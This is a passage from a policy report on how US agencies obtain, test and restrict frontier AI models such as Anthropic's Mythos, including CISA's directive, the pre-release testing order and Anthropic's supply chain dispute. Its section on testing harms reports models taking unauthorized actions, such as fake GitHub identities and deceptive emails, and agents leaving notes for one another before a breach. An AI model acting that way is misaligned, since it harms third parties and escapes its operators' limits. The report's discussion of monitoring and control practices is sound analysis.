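By late April, the federal CIO had identified ONCD as the office in charge. Its director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, according to Axios.

In June, several agency technology chiefs complained that they had heard almost nothing from ONCD. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* relied on five anonymous sources. Some CIOs wanted instructions for scanning their networks with Mythos, while others wanted to know why they didn't have it. One person said "Nobody briefed us" and described "zero communication" from the office.

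The most serious claims came from a single source, who said that ONCD had largely stopped technology leaders from making their own decisions about AI models and that there was a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. The source said agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while they watched private companies use the tools. Parts of the intelligence community already had access. ONCD did not respond to the reporters.

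The reported bar cannot have been complete, at least early on, because Anthropic held its own briefings for federal CIOs in early May. It is also unclear what authority ONCD would have used, since agency CIOs approve their own technology contracts. If there was a bar, it probably worked because few CIOs wanted to defy the White House over a company the president had publicly told agencies to drop. A judge had called the government's actions against Anthropic "arbitrary and capricious", according to an editor's note in Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, but the ruling did not require agencies to buy from the company.

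Another of the five sources was more sympathetic to ONCD. This person said the office had lobbied for broader access to frontier models in some cases, though its approach "may not be uniform". The source also said Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet". An agency would still have to confirm each flaw the model reported and decide how to respond. CIOs' eagerness for access also varied with how mature their security already was.

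CISA officials cited figures that month that support the point about repairs. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Verizon data in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. The data are not specific to federal agencies, but an organization with such a backlog would gain little at first from a longer list of flaws. Some CIOs drew the same conclusion and asked private companies to help them patch faster instead of waiting for the model.

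However, this argument is weaker for software that agencies write themselves. Microsoft and the Linux developers can scan their own products, and agencies benefit when they install the updates. Nobody outside the government is likely to scan the code behind a benefits system, so while agencies wait for access, attackers may be the only ones looking for its flaws.

### CISA's directive

The president's June executive order on AI security, EO 14409, gave CISA a part in deciding who gets access. The order directed CISA to work with OMB, the national security adviser and the national cyber director on guidance for defending civilian systems. One aim of the guidance was to make it easier for agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". That phrase lets officials decide that an agency should not have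 a particular model.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference in early June that the agency would offer federal partners "specific artificial intelligence platform access" before the end of the week, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He did not name a model in the reported remarks.

On 10 June CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, the same directive that later pushed FedRAMP to speed up its own patching rules. It sorts flaws by four questions:

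1. Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
2. Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole exploit?
4. Would a successful attack give control of the system?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. Less urgent flaws can wait longer. Agencies got 60 days to update their procedures for common vulnerabilities and 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the repair deadlines.

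CISA officials expected the faster schedule to be manageable because few flaws would qualify. In their analysis of one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA official who ran its catalogue of exploited flaws, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

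The key actions that CISA (2026) listed when it announced the directive require agencies to patch by risk, keep track of their exposed systems and let CISA scan them. None concerns access to an AI model, so the directive addresses the repair problem that ONCD's defender raised but not the CIOs' complaint about access. It may have made that complaint more pressing by tightening agencies' deadlines while attackers were getting faster.

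### Which agencies got the model

CISA got Mythos Preview around the time it issued the directive. On 11 June, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan other agencies' networks. Less than a week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had received access about a week earlier but still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

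"Full" access could mean that officials had dropped the idea of a modified version, at least for CISA, or just that CISA had moved beyond a trial. Either way, the agency apparently got the model before the rules for using it, the reverse of the order in Barbaccia's email.

| Agency | Reported access in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview by 19 April | Two unnamed sources, Axios |
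| CAISI | Testing Mythos Preview in April | Earlier reports cited by Axios |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access in April | Axios |
| CISA | No access on 21 April; full access from about 10 June | Unnamed sources, Axios and DiMolfetta |

On 12 June Anthropic cut off all customers from the successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the government demanded that it keep foreign nationals from using them. In late June the Commerce Department let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that these included government agencies, but did not name them. By 1 July the government was expected to lift the remaining controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Although the NSA had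 early access, the same outlet, Nextgov/FCW, had reported in June that parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute.

Reuters has the best account of how a civilian agency used Mythos. Raphael Satter reported on 6 July that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security across the government, was using the model to search government code for bugs. Three unnamed people described the work, and two of them said it had already uncovered many vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how serious the bugs were or how much code the team had covered.

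Having CISA do the scanning is a reasonable compromise. One trained team can serve many agencies, fewer people need logins to a dangerous model, and small agencies don't have to hire their own experts. But CISA, which has a much smaller staff than it had at the start of 2025, becomes a bottleneck. Each agency must also fix the problems the team finds.

An agency could also learn about flaws from other people's Mythos scans without using the model itself. Under the June order, the White House created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to software vendors, federal agencies and other operators.

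### On what terms

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases. But Nairametrics' *US lifts Anthropic ban, allows Mythos 5 access* (2026), which drew on Reuters, noted that it was not immediately clear which safeguards the company had adopted. After more than two months of talks, the official public description of the safeguards was still as vague as the one in Barbaccia's email.

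The choice of recipients was also unclear. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that nobody knew how officials picked the companies or why they excluded everyone else. OpenAI was then delaying GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Altman had a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection also applies to agencies, because a CIO whose department was left out had no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

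OMB had not issued a memorandum to fill the gap by early July, and CISA's later advice focused on ordinary defenses. On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies and said it had responded to numerous incidents. It referred back to the June directive for fixing vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. That advice is sound because CISA found that the agents use familiar techniques at greater speed and scale.

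CISA's influence over wider AI policy looked doubtful by then. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the White House had left CISA out of the new group. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

Anthropic published the most concrete terms. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Members of Project Glasswing were to move to the "Specialized Access" tier. Anthropic says the program is open to qualifying security professionals, which could presumably include an agency's own team. The team would still need its agency's approval to use the model, but Anthropic would decide whether it qualified and how many filters to remove.

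## Government testing of frontier models before release

The talks over Mythos began after Anthropic had announced the model and chosen its first users. Federal officials can also examine models earlier, through two voluntary channels that OMB does not run. One is a set of agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. The other is the process that President Trump created in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, after Mythos had alarmed officials in Washington.

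| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| In charge | Commerce | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) |
| Subject of the tests | National security risks in general | Advanced cyber abilities |
| Models | Those of five developers | Those above a classified threshold |
| Early access | No public time limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
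| Results | CAISI published some until 2026 | Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers |

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

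The agreements let CAISI test a model before release and keep studying it afterward. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Testers want these versions because a safeguard can hide an ability without removing it. If a model refuses to write malware, for example, the tester can't tell how good the malware would have been. But the tested version may differ a good deal from the one an agency would buy.

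Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Some testing can take place in classified settings. Officials want to catch threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists.

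CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement does not break them down by company, subject or result. The evaluations could have been anything from quick checks of a single skill to thorough investigations, so the total is mainly evidence that developers were submitting models for testing.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that CAISI had the staff or computing power for rigorous testing. She told CNN that the new partnerships might bring it more resources (Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

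CAISI's position has weakened since then. It is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

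Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it prominence and money. Both could happen, but as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its findings have been muted.

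Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. If an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the final booking could miss a serious mistake the agent made earlier.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the draft, cited a Politico report that the administration's AI czar, David Sacks, had raised the industry's concerns with Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly warned that reviews could slow innovation and that a voluntary framework might become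 mandatory. Other reports attributed the cancellation to the absence of top chief executives from the planned ceremony.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It matches the draft almost word for word, including its ban on compulsory licensing. The main change cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

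The cut was smaller than early reporting suggested. Axios reported in May that companies would share models *at least* 90 days before public release, but the draft said "up to 90 days", so a developer could have offered a week before or after the cut. The lower maximum still limits how much time officials can reasonably expect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could be too short to identify the risks.

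### How the order is meant to work

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. Together they lead to a process with five steps:

1. Officials use the classified benchmark to measure the cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
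3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners, which might be banks or power companies, get the model. Press accounts often describe the period as ending with public release, but that can come later, and the order doesn't set the time between partner access and public release.

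The second step is slightly ambiguous. The wording most directly gives the NSA director the decision on the threshold, but most readers think it also covers decisions on individual models. They are probably right, since the order assigns those decisions to nobody else.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would presumably stay below the threshold, so the government would have to test for that danger through CAISI.

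Section 3 also prohibits officials from using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post in which the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models, because it would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

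Section 3 does not mention OMB, which writes the government's rules for buying AI. Officials could involve OMB because they can coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", but it has no assigned role in setting the benchmark and threshold for which AI counts as dangerous, or in choosing partners. Under section 2, the OMB director advises CISA on defending civilian systems and had 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programs had money for applicants developing AI that detects software flaws.

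### The August framework

A White House official told reporters that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor. Officials reviewed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft reportedly attended. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds "a variety of smaller companies", though her Fortune colleague Beatrice Nolan heard that only a handful of companies attended. It was unclear whether the text was final, since attendees discussed a possible further event.

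The White House decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most public information comes from anonymous people who attended or heard about the meetings.

| Question | What sources described | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | The meaning of both terms |
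| At what stage? | As close to launch-ready as possible | Whether officials ever see earlier versions |
| How does the government protect them? | High-security storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access | Whether a developer's own staff must stop using the model |
| Who reviews them? | Officials from several agencies | The exact roles of NIST and CISA |
| Who gets early access? | Trusted partners | Their names and how officials choose them |

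Under the vague definition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to work with the government because their models are among the most powerful, while Meta and SpaceX might not, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* in the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026).

An advantage of testing a nearly finished model is that the testers examine more or less what customers will get. But by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent that.

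Officials chose to exclude open models, since the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed ones. The exclusion covers American open models as well as Chinese ones. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the process depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." This is a fair reason not to expect much from Chinese developers, but it doesn't explain why American makers of open models can't take part.

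Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that letting people download a model's weights doesn't make the model less risky. An open model also can't be recalled after release, which makes testing it beforehand more valuable. Because this process excludes open models, an agency office could run one whose hacking ability nobody had measured under it. In August, officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

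### The dispute over secrecy

The administration has said little about why the framework is secret, and Forlini could not establish whether national security was the reason. There are good security reasons to hide the benchmark. If the test questions were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. If the threshold were public, a company could also keep its model just below it.

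The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework. A foreign spy gains little from knowing how long a review lasts, which office is responsible or how a company can challenge a decision. The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has argued for flexibility. He told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He is probably right that detailed rules would age quickly, but officials can revise a public document too, as GSA did with its AI clause.

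Semafor noted that companies outside the meeting could face a complicated choice about whether to join a process they had not seen. Nolan reported that some makers of open models worry about being left out, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A small developer could lose a sale even if its model was safe, because it would have no official review to show the customer.

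Outside observers dislike the secrecy for quite different reasons:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable AI rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it.
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".
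- Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to be in charge, so that people can see and question its work.
- Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, saw a deeper problem in the lack of any predictable process set by law. He said that the framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies (The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*).

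Thierer wants less government review and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more, but they agree on this point. Neither can judge whether the framework is too strict or too lax without reading it.

The dispute reached the courts within a month. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. A week later, the White House had still not published the framework's text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

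The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise that would keep the benchmark secret. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the government's evaluations. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Their checks would take time out of a review that lasts 30 days at most. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, which seems easy to adopt because a bank can learn how to qualify without learning anything about the benchmark.

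### The NSA as judge and customer

The federation mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for weaknesses. That may slightly underrate CAISI, which had completed dozens of evaluations, but CAISI's small budget makes it a weak alternative.

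The NSA also wants the models for its own work. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) first reported the remark, which he made in a discussion of both the voluntary testing and the agency's own adoption of AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the deputy director did not name any companies or say whether the early-access arrangement was fully running.

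General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. A task force from the two organizations is working out how to put commercial models on their most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A former deputy commander of Cyber Command said such tools were becoming essential for attack and defense.

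This experience should make the NSA a better judge of what a model can do. It also gives the agency a reason to want early access that is unrelated to protecting the public. A developer that hands over an unreleased model can't easily tell whether it is dealing with a tester or a future customer. The order requires limits on use and protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but how well these separate the two roles depends on terms that remain secret.

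### When testing causes the harm

Strict storage rules for unreleased models make sense because tests can go wrong. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reported that the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. CAISI also tests models with safeguards removed, so it must guard against similar accidents.

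In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies created a new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, its actions would count as instructed, and the incident would be classed as ordinary cybersecurity.

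The agencies advise testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the test setup. They recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway and being able to shut it down quickly. This sensible advice covers the early stage that a review before launch misses. But the practices are voluntary, and no agency has to ask whether a vendor follows them.

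### Gold Eagle

The order also led to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. The Treasury houses it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. When Gold Eagle launched in July, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to collect and prioritize flaws from several industries.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could make pre-release testing more useful. If testers found that a new model could break into a common type of server, the clearinghouse could help the server's maker prepare a patch before the model's public release. But the order doesn't require testers to share their findings, so this would depend on the agencies' own arrangements.

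Banks are wary of sharing their own flaws. The Treasury had promised that their scan results would stay private and away from regulators, a promise that is hard to reconcile with Gold Eagle's job of sharing findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* that the biggest risk was sharing such information "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for a clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

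### The memorandum on national security AI

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a separate directive for the military, intelligence agencies and other users of national security systems. The directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about getting advanced models into service quickly. It gave defense and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October, to update their procurement processes for the "rapid onboarding" of models from several vendors.

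The memorandum also requires national security agencies to test and evaluate the AI they adopt, and it directed the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up standard methods for doing so. The agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or change it materially without the government's "knowledge and approval". Civilian agencies have much less control, since FedRAMP lets a provider add a new model and tell them afterward.

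The memorandum gives OMB a larger role than the order's testing section does, even though national security systems are mostly outside OMB's authority. It gave the OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in these systems that is as consistent as appropriate with OMB's civilian rules in M-25-21. The OMB director also reviews a joint strategy on AI risk, but the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, not OMB, review the new test methods.

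### Models the government has reviewed

The named cases all come from the weeks before the framework was finished:

- **Mythos 5 and Fable 5.** The government worked with Anthropic on the security of these models after their release, while they were under export controls in June.
- **GPT-5.6.** Officials worked closely with OpenAI before the public release in July.
- **3.5 Flash Cyber.** Google said on 21 July that it had made this model available to the government ahead of release.

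These cases are a reasonable guide to the framework, since Semafor reported that officials expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. They don't show that any model went through all five steps of the order. It isn't public whether the NSA director formally designated any of these models, or whether Google gave the government a month or a few days.

In the most recent account, published in Axios on 6 December, VandeHei described a much tougher process. He reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he didn't name them or explain what rejection involved. It might have meant a formal refusal, or just advice that a company chose to follow. The number of models and the reasons are uncertain because the report is one journalist's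 account of private conversations.

### Whether a test result affects a purchase

Neither channel gives a civilian agency a clear result to use when it buys a model. The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention the agencies that buy the models. Neither OMB's memoranda nor FedRAMP's rules require agencies to ask for a CAISI or NSA result.

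Suppose a security official at the Department of Labor wants to know whether a new chatbot is a covered frontier model. The official may not have the clearance to see the benchmark, and CAISI has stopped publishing. The developer is probably the best remaining source, but while it may know the answer, it might not be free to share it. The official could easily approve the chatbot without learning that another part of the government had serious concerns about it.

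In May, the White House's cyber office was working on a framework that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order Trump signed a month later contains no such requirement. It mentions agencies' use of covered frontier models only where it directs CISA to make access easier. A high score on the benchmark could therefore make a model more attractive to an agency that wants to find flaws in its own code.

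If a developer delays a model's release while officials test it, federal agencies usually have to wait to buy it. For national security systems, the methods NSPM-11 called for could also influence which model an agency chooses.

OMB could link civilian agencies to government testing without seeing any classified results. It could tell agencies to ask each vendor whether it had offered the model for testing and whether officials had attached conditions to the model's use. A short unclassified notice from the NSA to agency CIOs would be better, since the vendor has an interest in how it answers.

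### Whether a company can decline

Formally, a developer can refuse to take part. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* concludes that companies can decline without penalty. But the order doesn't forbid an agency from holding a refusal against a company that bids for a contract.

Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later. They had seen the government take two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

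NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too, and agencies can grant exceptions for no more than a year at a time. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements.

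Declining one voluntary review probably would not trigger termination, because the policies cover the AI that these agencies use rather than every model a company releases. A supplier that repeatedly refused tests of a model the military wanted to adopt would be at greater risk of termination. A developer with no federal customers has more freedom to refuse, though it would still have to consider export controls.

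The government has also made requests about companies' research. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The order has no provision for such a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies agreed.

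## How the government excludes a developer or blocks a model

When an agency and a developer can't agree on terms, the agency normally buys from another developer. The government went much further with Anthropic in 2026. In February and March it tried to exclude the company from federal and defense work, partly under two laws meant to protect government computers from sabotage. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched off both models for every customer. OMB had no visible part in either government action.

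### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The Claude Gov policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

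At first, the department did not treat these limits as a danger. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise. GSA proposed a similar term for civilian contracts in March and dropped it in June.

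Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a separate reason for each restriction. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. On weapons, he said Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon did not want a company to have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that account is right, the department had a reasonable complaint, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval. But that was an argument for using a different model, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors.

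On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. That threat is hard to reconcile with designating the company a risk, because it implies that the government needs what Anthropic makes. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

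### The president's order of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

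Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, its AI platform for agencies, and from the Multiple Award Schedule. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department officials were told to cancel everything with the company. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

The agencies took these steps because of a social media post. As of April, the government still had not issued government-wide instructions for carrying it out, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic later conceded that it had no evidence that the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB, had helped carry out the measures. The president got several agencies to drop a major supplier within a day, while OMB's ban on training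 commercial AI with agency data took a year and a half to become a mandatory GSA clause.

A federal judge in California blocked the removal on 26 March, and on 3 April GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products to their earlier status. Agencies could again get Claude through GSA's chat service and the Schedule.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March, each under a different statute, and Anthropic received a letter about each on 4 March. One letter cited section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress based on a 2010 provision. The other cited section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

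| Element | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Defense Department leaders | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that the agency buys, and the data on it |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" the system | The same first two acts, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product |
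| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Same |
| Notice to the company | The law does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand, except where an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

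Neither law let Hegseth bar defense contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded this in court and never defended that part of his post, but did not withdraw it.

Anthropic could win one case and lose the other within a month because the two cases reached court by separate routes. The company filed both on 9 March. Under the FASCSA route, a company that has received notice of its exclusion petitions the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

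### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and a final ruling on 27 August. In March she wrote that the measures looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation". By August she had the government's full record, in which a four-page memo by Michael contained the whole rationale for calling Anthropic a risk.

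Michael's main technical claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that this is impossible. The company hands over a finished model and can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that many defense suppliers could do something similar through an update.

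Lin held that Anthropic was not the kind of company section 3252 covers, because being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier a potential enemy of the United States. She read the words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly for months.

The department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations require:

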